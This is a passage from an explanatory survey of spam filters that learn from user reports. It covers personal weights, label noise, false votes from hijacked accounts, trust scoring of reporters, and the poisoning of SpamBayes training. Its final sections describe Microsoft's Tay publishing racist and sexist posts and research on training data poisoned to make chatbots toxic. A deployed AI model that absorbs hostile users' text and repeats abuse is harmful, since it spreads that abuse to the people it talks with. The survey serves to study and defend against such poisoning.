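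That result depended on knowing the correct label of every earlier message. Most Hotmail users pressed the junk button only now and then, so Chang and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate spam(u). The first adds the user's reports to the number of spam messages the filter has probably caught. If the filter has hidden 40 of someone's 100 messages and is right 90% of the time, about 36 of those are spam, and 4 reports bring the total to 40. The second also counts unreported spam, by assuming that the remaining 60 messages contain spam at the overall rate. If that rate is 50%, the total rises to 70.

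The second method did better when users reported little of their spam and worse when they reported most of it. With a simulated reporting rate of 20%, both methods raised the share of spam caught from 37% to about 43%. The gain was much smaller than with complete labels, but it came from clicks the service already collected. The simulation chose the reported messages at random, whereas real users may report some kinds of spam more readily than others.

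The model's simplicity is also its main weakness. Its only information about Ben is a number for how much spam he gets, so it can't learn that he wants offers from a bookshop but not from an airline.

### One table for shared and personal weights

In *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009), Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues at Yahoo gave each user a personal weight for every word. Their data consisted of 3.2 million messages from 433,167 users and contained 40 million different words. Storing one weight for each combination of user and word would take roughly 16 trillion numbers.

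The hashing trick puts all the weights in one table of fixed size. A hash function turns any string of characters into a number in a given range, here the position of a slot in the table. The same string always leads to the same slot, so the program needs no dictionary of words and users.

Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, use the example of a user called "barney" who likes mail containing the word "viagra". When such a message arrives, the filter looks up a shared weight under "viagra" and a personal weight under "barney_viagra". If the shared weight is 2 and the personal weight is −3, they add up to −1, so the word counts slightly in favour of delivering the message to barney. For a user without a personal weight, the same word counts 2 towards spam. The filter adds up the weights for all the words in the message and compares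 the total with a threshold. When barney labels the message, training adjusts both the shared and personal weights.

A table with fewer slots than strings must have collisions, in which unrelated strings land in the same slot and share a weight. To reduce the harm, a second hash function gives each string a plus or minus sign, and the program multiplies the weight by that sign. The errors from collisions then tend to cancel out. For a message x to user u, the score is

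score = x · (w₀ + wᵤ) + distortion + interference

The first part is the score the filter would give with unlimited memory. Here w₀ is the shared weights and wᵤ is the personal ones. Distortion comes from collisions within the same set of weights, and interference comes from other users' weights. Both tend to shrink as the table grows. Weinberger and colleagues found an error they could not repair in their first published proof of this, and replaced that proof with one that applies when no single word dominates a message.

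The researchers trained the system on ten days of mail and tested it on the next four, with the filter's threshold set to hide 1% of legitimate messages. A table of about 4.2 million slots that included personal weights reduced missed spam by 30% on average compared with a shared filter alone. Users who had labelled the most mail saw reductions of up to 65%. Yahoo did not allow the researchers to publish the absolute error rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how much spam still got through.

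Users who had labelled nothing during the ten training days also got almost 20% less spam, even though their personal weights were untrained. Weinberger and colleagues attributed this to the shared weights. In a single filter, barney's labels weaken the evidence against "viagra" for everyone. Personal weights can absorb such unusual preferences, along with some deliberately false votes, which leaves the shared weights to represent what most users agree on. People who labelled little or nothing benefited only if the table was large enough. In a small table, collisions helped the most active users at the expense of the others.

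These results don't show whether Chang's model or the hashing trick is better, because the teams used different mail and false positive rates. In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack tested a third approach that falls between the two in size. Its filters had only 2 to 64 features, so a service could keep one in fast memory for each user. Combined with a shared filter, they matched or beat strong filters that used millions of features.

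### Complaint limits for bulk senders

User reports remain central to Gmail's spam filtering. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022), a statement by one of Gmail's product managers, describes the method as "machine learning powered by user feedback". The filters also consider the sender's network address and domain, and whether bulk senders authenticate their mail. The statement refers to several "AI-driven filters" but does not mention language models reviewing reported messages.

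Google now also uses reports to set public limits for senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender who does this once keeps the status permanently. Since February 2024, bulk senders have had to authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe. In November 2025 Google began enforcing these requirements more strictly, including by rejecting some mail.

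Google tells senders to keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For 5,000 messages that reach the inbox, those limits are 5 and 15 reports. Delivery gets worse as the rate rises above 0.1%, and more sharply from 0.3%. Senders above 0.3% also lose Google's help with delivery problems until they have stayed below that rate for seven consecutive days.

Such low limits make sense only because few people report mail they dislike. If 20% of a newsletter's readers consider it spam but only one in a hundred of those readers reports it, its reported rate is 0.2%. A newsletter that Chang's pollsters would have classed as gray could therefore stay under the upper limit. An equally unpopular newsletter could exceed it if its unsubscribe link were harder to find and more readers reported it instead of unsubscribing.

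The spam rate can also fall because Gmail is filtering out more of a sender's mail. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* defines the rate as the share of messages that recipients mark as spam after delivery to the inboxes of "engaged" users. Suppose all 10,000 of a sender's messages reach the inbox and 40 people report them, a rate of 0.4%. If Gmail then sends 9,000 of the sender's next 10,000 messages to spam, and only one person reports any of the remaining 1,000, the rate drops to 0.1% although the sender has changed nothing. Google warns that a high rate can suddenly fall to zero in this way. Its reputation ratings also count messages that Gmail itself marked as spam, so a sender can have a low complaint rate and a poor reputation.

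### The dispute over political mail

Political fundraising messages are a clear case of gray mail, and Republican senders in the United States say that Gmail's filter treats theirs unfairly. In October 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google, alleging that Gmail had sent the committee's messages to spam for a short period each month from February to September. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*, the complaint cited a North Carolina State University study in which Gmail marked about 68% of Republican campaign emails as spam, against 8% of Democratic ones.

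Google denies any political bias. Kumaran wrote in May 2022 that people had misunderstood academic research on the subject and that the researchers had since clarified their findings. When the dispute returned in 2025, a Google spokeswoman said that the filter uses signals such as whether many people mark a message as spam and whether a sender's mail is often marked as spam, according to heise online's *FTC to Google*. The company says it applies these signals regardless of party.

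The senders' figures and Google's explanation could both be right. A filter that follows reports will hide more Republican mail if recipients report more of it, and they may do so because of how campaigns collect addresses and how often they send mail. Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) cites experts who track spam worldwide and say that the Republican fundraising platform WinRed uses increasingly spammier methods than its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. But a supporter who wants the messages can still lose them because other people complained, and Google's explanation doesn't show that this is fair to that supporter.

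The filter also drew on sources other than user reports. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports that Google stopped using a popular spam blacklist in September 2025 because it was wrongly flagging emails. Barrabi also describes a study by Ellis and Powell, who found that first-time WinRed donations from users of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo had fallen 75% below normal in the preceding eleven weeks. They estimated that this episode and an earlier one involving only Outlook cost Republicans $117 million. The estimate concerns lost donations, so it doesn't show how many recipients wanted the mail.

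US officials have taken up the complaints but have not determined whether the filter is biased. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, wrote to Google's parent company that Gmail's filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice. Ferguson relied on recent press reports and public comments. The letter did not announce a new investigation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

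On January 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the RNC's whole suit in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The judges reasoned that filtering is a service Google provides to its users, and the RNC did not claim to be a user. They added that a legal duty to protect senders could discourage useful spam filtering. They also refused an injunction because, by the RNC's own account, the problem had stopped in October 2022. The court did not rule on whether Gmail had treated the parties differently, and its decision does not set a precedent.

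Google has offered political senders a way around its spam filter. It ran a pilot from September 2022 to January 2023, after the Federal Election Commission approved the plan. More than 2,700 public commenters had opposed the plan and one had supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides*. In August 2026 Google announced that the programme would return on September 8, ahead of the midterm elections. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic digital strategist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Google had created "a VIP lane for campaigns" and that users would receive a flood of unwanted mail.

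User reports still limit this exemption. Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026) lists the conditions, which include authentication with SPF and DKIM and an average complaint rate below 0.3% over 14 days. If verified mail does reach the inbox, this rate will be easier to interpret than an ordinary sender's, because the filter will not have removed some of the mail before users could report it. The limit still allows large campaigns many reports, since one that reaches a million inboxes with each message can draw up to 2,999 each time and remain in the programme.

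## 2005 to 2009: measuring how often spam labels are wrong

Trained on the correct labels supplied in the TREC tests, the best filters got fewer than 0.5% of messages wrong. When researchers asked people to sort mail, they typically mislabelled between 3% and 7% of it. Filters trained on these faulty labels could still become more accurate than the labels, so researchers had no reliable answer key for scoring them.

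### Checking the labels by public vote

The TREC organisers had used filters to help label their public collection of 92,189 messages. Cormack and Lynam describe the procedure in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*. They start with provisional labels and run several filters on the mail. A person then rechecks every message on which a filter disagrees with the provisional label, and corrects the label if it is wrong. They repeat this until a round produces no corrections. Researchers call the result a gold standard, but it can still contain errors, because nobody rechecks a message when its provisional label is wrong and every filter agrees with it.

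Cormack and Lynam applied the procedure to the 49,086 messages in their comparison of rules with learning. The recipient had regularly checked both the inbox and the spam folder and reported the filter's mistakes. Even so, about 430 of the resulting labels (0.88%) were wrong. All but eight were on spam messages still labeled "ham".

John Graham-Cumming, an independent consultant, asked the public to check the TREC collection. *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a website that opened in April 2006 and showed visitors random messages from the collection. They saw each message as it would look in Microsoft Outlook, along with its raw text, and chose "This is Spam", "This is Ham" or "I'm not sure". To keep out automated votes, the site made them copy distorted letters before each batch of up to ten messages. Visitors misread about a fifth of these puzzles.

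The first 207,000 votes covered 81,013 messages, and the voters agreed with the TREC label on 92% of them. Another 1,894 messages had a single vote, which contradicted the label, and 2,992 had tied votes. On the remaining 1,618, several people had voted and the majority disagreed with TREC. Some of these labels were wrong, such as the one marking a message to an alumni mailing list as spam. In other cases the voters were wrong, marking genuine e-cards and marketing mail from US Airways as spam, and many marked a fraudulent PayPal message as legitimate.

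Earlier measurements had put human accuracy higher, at 99.84% for the developer of one spam filter, who tested himself, and 99.46% for the public in a test by Graham-Cumming. From the first SpamOrHam votes, Graham-Cumming estimated that people got about 2% of messages wrong. The 1,618 contradicted labels are also 2% of the messages with votes, but pooling votes hides many individual mistakes. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives an error rate of 6.7% for individual SpamOrHam labels.

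That figure depends on the TREC labels being correct. Cormack and Kołcz also estimated the error rate by comparing two votes on each of 80,476 messages. If each vote is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, the two disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). They disagreed on 10% of the messages, which makes p slightly more than 5%. But this method misses mistakes that many people share, because two people who fall for the same fraud cast the same vote.

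SpamOrHam voters were also reading strangers' mail, so they could not know whether an Enron employee had signed up for an offer. The Hotmail volunteers labelled their own mail, and *Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (Yih, Goodman and Hulten, 2006) estimated that "very roughly 3%" of their labels were errors. Some errors were obvious, such as when a volunteer approved a virus or a love letter sent to thousands of people. But if half the recipients of a newsletter called it spam, the researchers often couldn't tell mistakes from differences in taste. Yih and colleagues later described such gray mail as a special kind of label noise.

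Some groups of labellers did worse than 7%. For *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack paid one cent per message to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers spent an average of 16 seconds on each message and mislabelled 5% of one collection and 16% of another. Workers on the first collection needed a better record of past work, but its messages may also have been easier.

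### Random mistakes and real ones

Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, trained leading filters, including recent TREC winners, on faulty labels and found that the errors could make the filters perform worse or even fail.

Logistic regression learns most from surprising labels, so even a good filter can be vulnerable to wrong ones. If it gives a spam message a 99% probability of being spam and the user labels the message as ham by mistake, each of the message's weights moves 99 times as far as it would after a correct label. As the filter becomes more accurate, more of its large updates come from wrong labels. Naive Bayes only adds one to a count. It performs worse than logistic regression when the labels are perfect, but Cormack and Mojdeh note that errors in 5% of the labels hardly affect it.

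One remedy is to limit the influence of any single label. Developers can do this in logistic regression by lowering the learning rate. In a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary with a wide gap between spam and ham, they can allow more training messages to fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

Sculley and Cormack tested several remedies on two kinds of label noise. For random noise, software reverses each label with the same probability, whatever the message contains. Natural noise is the mistakes real people make, here taken from SpamOrHam. The remedies worked on random noise, but natural noise remained difficult. An SVM adjusted for noise did well with random errors but only moderately well with human ones.

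A likely reason is that people's mistakes depend on what they are reading. *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* (Kołcz and Cormack, 2009) showed that label errors were much more common for some kinds of message than for others. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 5% of the labels on every kind of mail are wrong, and the correct labels far outnumber them. But if 400 of the errors are legitimate shop offers that users called spam, and the collection has only 600 such offers, two thirds of the labels on them are wrong, so a filter will learn to hide them. Lowering the learning rate does not help, because the filter still receives twice as many wrong labels as correct ones for these offers.

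Cormack and Lynam's attentive user made few errors, but they fit this pattern. Of the eight legitimate messages still labelled as spam, four came from news services, three from mailing lists and one from an online transaction. None was personal, although personal messages made up about half of the legitimate mail. Three of the eight were automated messages that arrived from one source on the same day.

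The pattern also makes the data harder to clean. A common method uses a trained filter's confidence to find messages with suspicious labels, which the developer can then remove. Kołcz and Cormack found that such methods tended to pick out the messages that people are likely to mislabel. This helps to find errors, but removing all of these messages could leave the filter with few examples of the most difficult kinds of mail. Kołcz and Cormack instead modelled different kinds of message separately, and their results beat the best published figures on two standard collections.

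### How wrong labels distort a test

Label errors also affect the measurement of a filter's accuracy. Suppose the filter is wrong on a share e of the messages, the test labels are wrong on a share n, and both are wrong on a share b. Because there are only two categories, a filter and a label that are both wrong agree with each other, and the test counts the filter's answer as correct. The test records an error only when exactly one of them is wrong. The filter alone is wrong on e − b of the messages and the label alone on n − b, so

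apparent error = (e − b) + (n − b) = e + n − 2b

The overlap b can be anything from zero to the smaller of the two error rates. If the labels have an error rate of 6% and a filter has a true error rate of 0.5%, the filter's apparent error rate is 6.5% when the filter and the labels are never wrong on the same message, and 5.5% when the label is also wrong wherever the filter is. For a filter with a true error rate of 1%, the range is 5% to 7%. The worse filter can therefore score 5% while the better one scores 6.5%, and a larger test would not correct the order.

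A researcher can remove the distortion if the errors are independent. In that case b = e × n, and the formula gives

e = (apparent error − n) / (1 − 2n)

If n is 6%, an apparent error of 6.88% means a true error of 1%. But the researcher has to know n precisely, because if n is really 5.5%, the same apparent error means a true error of 1.55%.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful when the training and test labels come from similar people. If most users report an airline's offers as spam, a filter trained on their reports will hide the offers. Similar users will also label the offers as spam in the test data, so the test will show no error even though the mail was legitimate.

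### Building better test labels from several filters

Cormack and Kołcz looked for a way to get more accurate test labels without having anyone recheck tens of thousands of messages. They used the 80,476 TREC messages that had at least two SpamOrHam votes. For each message, they used one vote as the training label and another as an independent judgement for testing. They trained 17 filters, including noise-tolerant versions, on the first set of votes, then combined the filters' scores to produce new test labels.

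Different filters use different scales, so the method first converts each score s into a common one:

log (number of labelled spam messages scoring s or less / number of labelled ham messages scoring s or more)

A message gets a high value if most spam scores below it and little ham scores above it. Logistic regression then sets the weight of each filter, and the combined score determines whether the new label is "spam" or "ham". The combination can be more accurate than the votes used to train it because an isolated wrong vote has little effect on most of the filters.

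The table shows each filter's error rate according to three answer keys. Cormack and Kołcz set the thresholds so that each filter's false positive and false negative rates were equal.

| Filter, trained on SpamOrHam votes | Scored with other votes (%) | Scored with TREC labels (%) | Scored with combined filters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, standard settings | 9.71 | 5.99 | 5.37 |
| SVM, adjusted for noise | 6.76 | 1.82 | 0.85 |
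| Logistic regression, standard settings | 8.30 | 4.27 | 3.61 |
| Logistic regression, lower learning rate | 6.90 | 2.13 | 1.26 |
| Naive Bayes | 8.64 | 4.62 | 3.60 |

More than 5% of the votes the adjusted SVM had learned from were wrong, but it was wrong on only 1.82% of messages, even when measured against the TREC labels. Without the combined labels, Cormack and Kołcz could say only that its true error rate was probably between about 0.9% and 3.6%.

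They also checked whether the adjusted SVM was more accurate than the TREC labels themselves. They took only the messages on which the two disagreed and used the second SpamOrHam vote to decide each case. The votes favoured the SVM more often than chance would explain. Such a comparison works with unreliable judges, provided their errors are independent and they are right more often than not. It shows which of two sets of answers is better, but not how accurate either is.

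The choice of answer key also changed the order of the filters, as the formula allows. The measure was the chance that a filter scores a random spam message lower than a random ham message. For the adjusted SVM, this was 0.30% with the TREC labels, about the middle of the 17 filters, and 0.041% with the combined labels, the best of all the filters.

Cormack and Kołcz therefore questioned the earlier finding that natural noise did more harm than random noise. They argued that errors in the test labels had made the adjusted SVM look much worse than it was. With the combined labels, filters trained on human votes scored about as well as Sculley and Cormack's filters had with random noise. Cormack and Kołcz concluded that noise-tolerant filters do "not quite as well as the best filters with clean data", but much better than the earlier study had suggested.

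Their argument depends partly on treating the majority opinion of all potential SpamOrHam voters as correct. The voters called about 60% of the messages spam, compared with 57% for the TREC organisers, so the two groups seem to have defined spam slightly differently. Under the majority standard, a fraud that fools most voters counts as ham and a filter that delivers it has made no mistake, so the most harmful kind of systematic error is excluded. The evidence that human errors cluster by type of message still holds, but how much those errors harm a well-adjusted filter remains uncertain.

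The combined labels could also contain mistakes that all the filters share, since they all relied on the messages' text. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledged this risk of "group think", which would make the filters' error rates look too low. They repeated the exercise on 198,574 messages that customers of a large email provider had labelled themselves. The apparent error rate of Bogofilter, an open-source learning filter, fell from 4.49% to 1.07%. But this collection had no gold standard, so they could not check how much of the improvement was real.

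These results support training filters on users' labels, including the mistaken ones, but testing them with more accurate labels. The mistakes belong in the training data because a filter in normal use has to learn from labels that contain them.

Sculley and Cormack followed this practice in *Going Mini*, training filters on human labels and scoring them against the gold standard. On two of the three collections, several filters with at most 64 features beat an SVM that used every available feature. A filter with so few weights has less capacity to memorise individual labelling mistakes.

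### Mistakes that nobody reports

These experiments supplied a label for every training message. In normal use, many labels are missing, and the missing ones are not a random sample. Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) considers the extreme case of one-sided feedback, in which users never look in the spam folder.

This can cripple a perceptron, which changes its weights only after a mistake. Every correction it receives pushes it towards hiding more mail. Suppose it delivers a fake invoice and the user reports it. The perceptron raises the weights of the words in the message, including "invoice". A genuine invoice may then go to the spam folder, where nobody sees it or reports the mistake, so the weight never comes down.

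Email programs usually treat unreported messages as correctly sorted. Cormack and Kołcz warned that labels collected this way may be even less accurate than those people give when asked. These labels also distort a test in the opposite direction from the SpamOrHam votes. Suppose a filter is wrong on 1% of messages, and users report one fifth of these mistakes and make no false reports. The unreported mistakes, 0.8% of messages, count as correct, so the filter's measured error rate is 0.2%, one fifth of the true rate. If users report fewer of its mistakes, the filter will seem to improve.

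Some evidence suggests that people do check their spam folders. In *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008), the security publication Virus Bulletin reported a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to its website. Of these, 52% said they checked regularly, 26% occasionally and 12% never. But readers of a security site probably check more than most people, and someone who finds a lost message may read it without correcting the filter. In 2007, Google's engineers wrote that few Gmail users reported such mistakes.

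An operator can get some of the missing labels by deliberately delivering messages that the filter would otherwise hide. Researchers call this problem "apple tasting", because a person sorting apples learns whether one is good only by biting into it. Existing methods could adapt an ordinary learning program to one-sided feedback by making it deliver some of the messages it classified as spam. Sculley found that these methods could collect more labels than the filter needed, and that it was often more efficient to concentrate on doubtful messages, using the random rule that selects messages for labeling more often when their scores are near the threshold.

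To Sculley's surprise, filters that also trained on near misses coped well without modification. When such a filter delivers a legitimate message that scored just below the spam threshold, it lowers the weights of the words in that message. It therefore gets some corrections in favour of legitimate mail even if the user never opens the spam folder.

Asking people to judge doubtful messages takes up their time and shows them some spam that the filter could have hidden. Cormack and Mojdeh's tests limited these requests to at most 1.4% of the mail. Showing people a doubtful message is riskier when it is a fraud. Graham-Cumming warned that users who retrieve a phishing message from quarantine could teach the filter to let more phishing through, and in a shared filter that mistake would also affect people who had never seen the original message.

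## 2004 to 2026: users who give false feedback on purpose

Anyone with an account can vote in a shared webmail filter, including people who want it to make mistakes. A spammer gains if false "Not spam" votes keep a campaign in inboxes longer, and a shop could gain if false spam reports hide a competitor's offers. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) classify attacks that let hostile material through as integrity violations and attacks that block legitimate material as availability violations.

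### Votes from hijacked accounts

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes "vote gaming" found in four months of voting records from a large webmail provider. Spammers were using infected computers to control large numbers of other people's email accounts. They had already been sending spam from such accounts, and now also used them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The filter recorded that spam as legitimate, so the network addresses behind it could keep sending for longer.

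Honest "not spam" votes are scarce, which gives false ones more influence. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, studied a large email provider whose users reported about 1.5 million messages a day as spam but only 30,000 as wrongly filtered. At such a provider, 30,000 false votes a day would add 2% to the spam reports but double the "not spam" votes.

A vote from a hijacked account is hard to recognise on its own, because the account belongs to a real person. Ramachandran and colleagues used clustering, which groups items by similarity, to identify 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably taken over, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The method was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods designed to find accounts that send spam. But at the same false positive rate, a service with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000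 of them, so ignoring a suspect account's votes would be safer than closing it.

Bursztein wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not say how much extra spam reached users.

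One defence is to limit how much each user or network address contributes to the training data. If each vote from an account counts half as much as the one before, 5,000 false votes from one spammer's account add up to less than two full votes. The same 5,000 votes from 5,000 hijacked accounts would count in full, however, and Bursztein says that such limits have helped create a black market in accounts and addresses.

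Bursztein also recommends two checks on the filter. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same mail to see how much their decisions differ. They can also refuse to release a new version unless it correctly sorts a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages.

False feedback can also harm legitimate businesses. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the Apple and Google stores. Bursztein advises operators to combine reports with other evidence before penalising anyone. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from false votes arranged them, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to avoid detection.

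### Honest labels on hostile mail

An attacker can spoil a filter even when every label is correct. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from the words in a message. They made it useless by controlling only 1% of the training messages. A more focused attack stopped the victim from receiving particular messages.

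Users were right to label the hostile messages as spam, but the messages contained words that are common in ordinary mail. In the earlier word-counting example, "meeting" divided the odds of spam by 15. If the user then labels 20 hostile messages containing "meeting" as spam, the word occurs in 22 of 220 spam messages instead of 2 of 200, and divides the odds by only 1.5. When this happens to many words at once, the filter starts to hide ordinary mail.

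Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences, and Barreno and colleagues later described one that reduced the damage from some of the attacks. Checking whether users vote honestly would not help against the attacks. An operator could detect the damage by testing the filter on a fixed collection of normal mail before releasing it.

### Weighting reporters by their record

An operator can counter false votes by giving more weight to people whose earlier reports were reliable. The commercial filter Cloudmark already did this, but its developers had published few details. Zheleva and colleagues described a complete system and tested it.

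Their system groups nearly identical messages into campaigns and gives each user a trust value between 0 and 1. New users start at 0, and a user's reports count only when their trust is above a threshold. For each campaign, the system adds up the trust of the trusted users who have reported it. If the total is high enough, it classifies the campaign as spam.

A user gains trust by being among the first to report a campaign that the system then classifies as spam:

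new trust = old trust + α × (1 − old trust)

A user loses trust by pressing "Not spam" on a message from such a campaign:

new trust = old trust − β × old trust

In the main test α was 0.3, β was 0.5 and the trust threshold was 0.3. Suppose Carla has just opened an account. Each reward closes 30% of the remaining gap to 1, so three rewards raise her trust from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66. If she then votes "Not spam" on a recognised spam campaign, her trust halves to 0.33. A second such vote reduces it to 0.16, below the threshold, and her reports stop counting. Users can gain trust only once per period, such as a day, but they lose it with every wrong "Not spam" vote.

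Zheleva and colleagues ran the system on 30 days of stored reports about spam that the provider's existing filter had missed. They started with people who had reported spam correctly and promptly. One group of 2,089 trusted users grew to 2,558 in 20 days. A single group reported only 5% to 14% of the known spam campaigns on an average day, because most people seldom reported anything. Twenty groups combined had 34,803 members, less than 1% of the provider's accounts, but reported 43.8% of the campaigns. Members of these groups sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the message, compared with 83.5% for other users.

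A campaign counts toward the 43.8% figure if a single trusted user reported it. Coverage fell sharply when the system required several reports, as a real service would need to do for safety. Choosing good reporters at the start mattered more than the trust updates, since the twenty groups already covered 40.8% before they grew. The researchers had no reliable labels for legitimate mail, so they could not measure how often trusted users wrongly reported a message.

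The stored reports also contained no attempts to game the system, so Zheleva and colleagues simulated some. Of 1,000 users, 150 were malicious and did half of the reporting. They mostly cast false "not spam" votes but also reported some real spam to gain trust. Users now needed a trust value of 0.9 for their reports to count.

| Gain from a correct report (α) | Loss from a wrong "not spam" vote (β) | Malicious share of trusted group | Share of honest users who were trusted |
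|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |

With the most lenient settings in the table, malicious users made up 14% of the trusted group, almost the same as their 15% share of all accounts. The strictest settings kept them out but also excluded 22% of the honest users.

### New accounts, patient attackers and honest minorities

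Starting everyone at zero prevents a spammer from gaining influence by opening accounts. It also makes the system ignore honest newcomers, and a spammer who ruins one account's record can still open another. Zheleva and colleagues note that providers can make this harder by charging for accounts or linking them to a mobile phone.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a live system that keeps public ratings of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people. Ratings from new accounts count immediately. The system's only built-in protection is a rule against reviewing one's own agent, and operators can easily get around it with new accounts. The researchers identified suspicious groups of reviewers by tracing where their accounts' money came from. When they removed these reviewers' feedback, many agents had no ratings left.

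A patient attacker can also earn trust honestly and misuse it later. After n rewards, a new user's trust is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If α is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9, the user needs 22 rewards, which takes at least 22 days if the system gives one a day. With β at 0.9, one wrong "not spam" vote then cuts the user's trust to 0.09, and the user needs 21 more rewards to reach the threshold again. Even with these settings, simulated attackers who always reported spam correctly got into the trusted group.

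Zheleva and colleagues limited the damage by not letting "not spam" votes clear a campaign. Malicious users who had become trusted could still weaken the system by no longer reporting spam, or join together to report a legitimate newsletter. In the main test, a campaign counted as spam when the combined trust of the users who reported it exceeded 0.2% of the number of trusted users. For the group of 34,803, the threshold was about 70, which 70 fully trusted accounts could reach. Personal mail is safer because other users rarely receive a similar message.

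*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) describes the same risk for Community Notes, the feature on X that lets users add context to posts and rate each other's notes. The paper proposes giving more influence to people whose ratings track a note's estimated quality. It acknowledges that someone could gain influence by rating many notes honestly, then use it to rate a few targeted notes dishonestly. Coordinated groups could also shift the quality estimates, which would make honest people who disagreed look unreliable.

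Honest users can lose trust even when nobody is attacking the system, because Zheleva's system measures agreement with the trusted group. Suppose Carla has a trust value of 0.66 and wants a newsletter that the group considers spam. If she presses "Not spam" on three issues, her trust falls to 0.08, although each vote was accurate for her. Such disagreements are common with gray mail. Zheleva and colleagues reply that these users regain trust if they agree with the group about other mail. But the group still has trouble discovering its own mistakes, because people join it by agreeing with its members and lose influence by objecting. Yahoo's personal weights were better suited to users like Carla.

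### What Tay learned

Chatbot users can supply hostile text as well as false votes. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at young Americans, on Twitter and two messaging services in March 2016. Within a day it had posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after more than 96,000 tweets. The public evidence that Tay learned from its users is weak, although it became a standard example of users corrupting an AI system by teaching it.

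Microsoft's first statement about Tay encouraged this explanation: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Fortune, 2016). The company later blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability (Wikipedia, *Tay (chatbot)*).

The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst copied what users had told it to repeat. Its report also describes offensive replies that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. An IEEE Spectrum retrospective gives this reply as an example of Tay absorbing language from hostile users, but Tay could have produced it from text it had trained on before its release. Both articles are in the AI Incident Database.

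IEEE Spectrum describes Tay's ability to repeat users' words as a built-in function, whereas Wikipedia says it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built it in or Tay learned it. Users certainly got a live chatbot to publish abuse within hours, but it is unclear how much of that abuse came from learning.

### Separating helpers from trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta investigated how a system could learn from the public without learning from trolls. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using 200 labelled messages from simulated users who supplied about ten each. Helpers labelled every message correctly, while ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. The classifier's error rate, averaged across safe and unsafe messages, was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls.

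To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the training data into parts and predicted the labels in each part using a model trained on the others. Removing every label that disagreed with the prediction reduced the error rate to 19%. Removing all data from users with many disagreements reduced it only to 23%, partly because trolls also gave some correct labels. The best method removed all data from the worst users and the suspicious labels from everyone else. Its error rate was 12%, compared with 8% when the researchers, who knew which users were trolls, removed all the trolls' data.

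The researchers also tried a softer method that averages the evidence for a label with the user's record. If the model gives a label a 60% chance of being right and the same user's other labels average 20%, equal weighting gives the label a score of 40%. If the other labels average 90%, the score is 75%, so the system is more likely to keep the label.

These methods failed against trolls who sent only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 21% without filtering and between 28% and 38% with the methods that considered each user's record. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly due to a lack of correctly labelled examples of such messages. When there were no trolls, the method that did best against ordinary trolls raised the error rate from 4% to 5% by discarding honest labels.

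The researchers then tested the softer method on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Paid workers judged which messages were bad, and the method identified these better when it considered the same user's other messages. The trolls were real this time, but the researchers analysed the conversations afterwards and did not measure whether the trolls had made BlenderBot 3 worse.

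### Corrupting a shared chatbot through ratings

Developers who train a chatbot on users' conversations have to account for hostile users. *Optimus* (2025) cites earlier research in which a chatbot became toxic after training on data that contained just 1% toxic conversations. It proposes a defence that treats all conversations used for training as untrusted.

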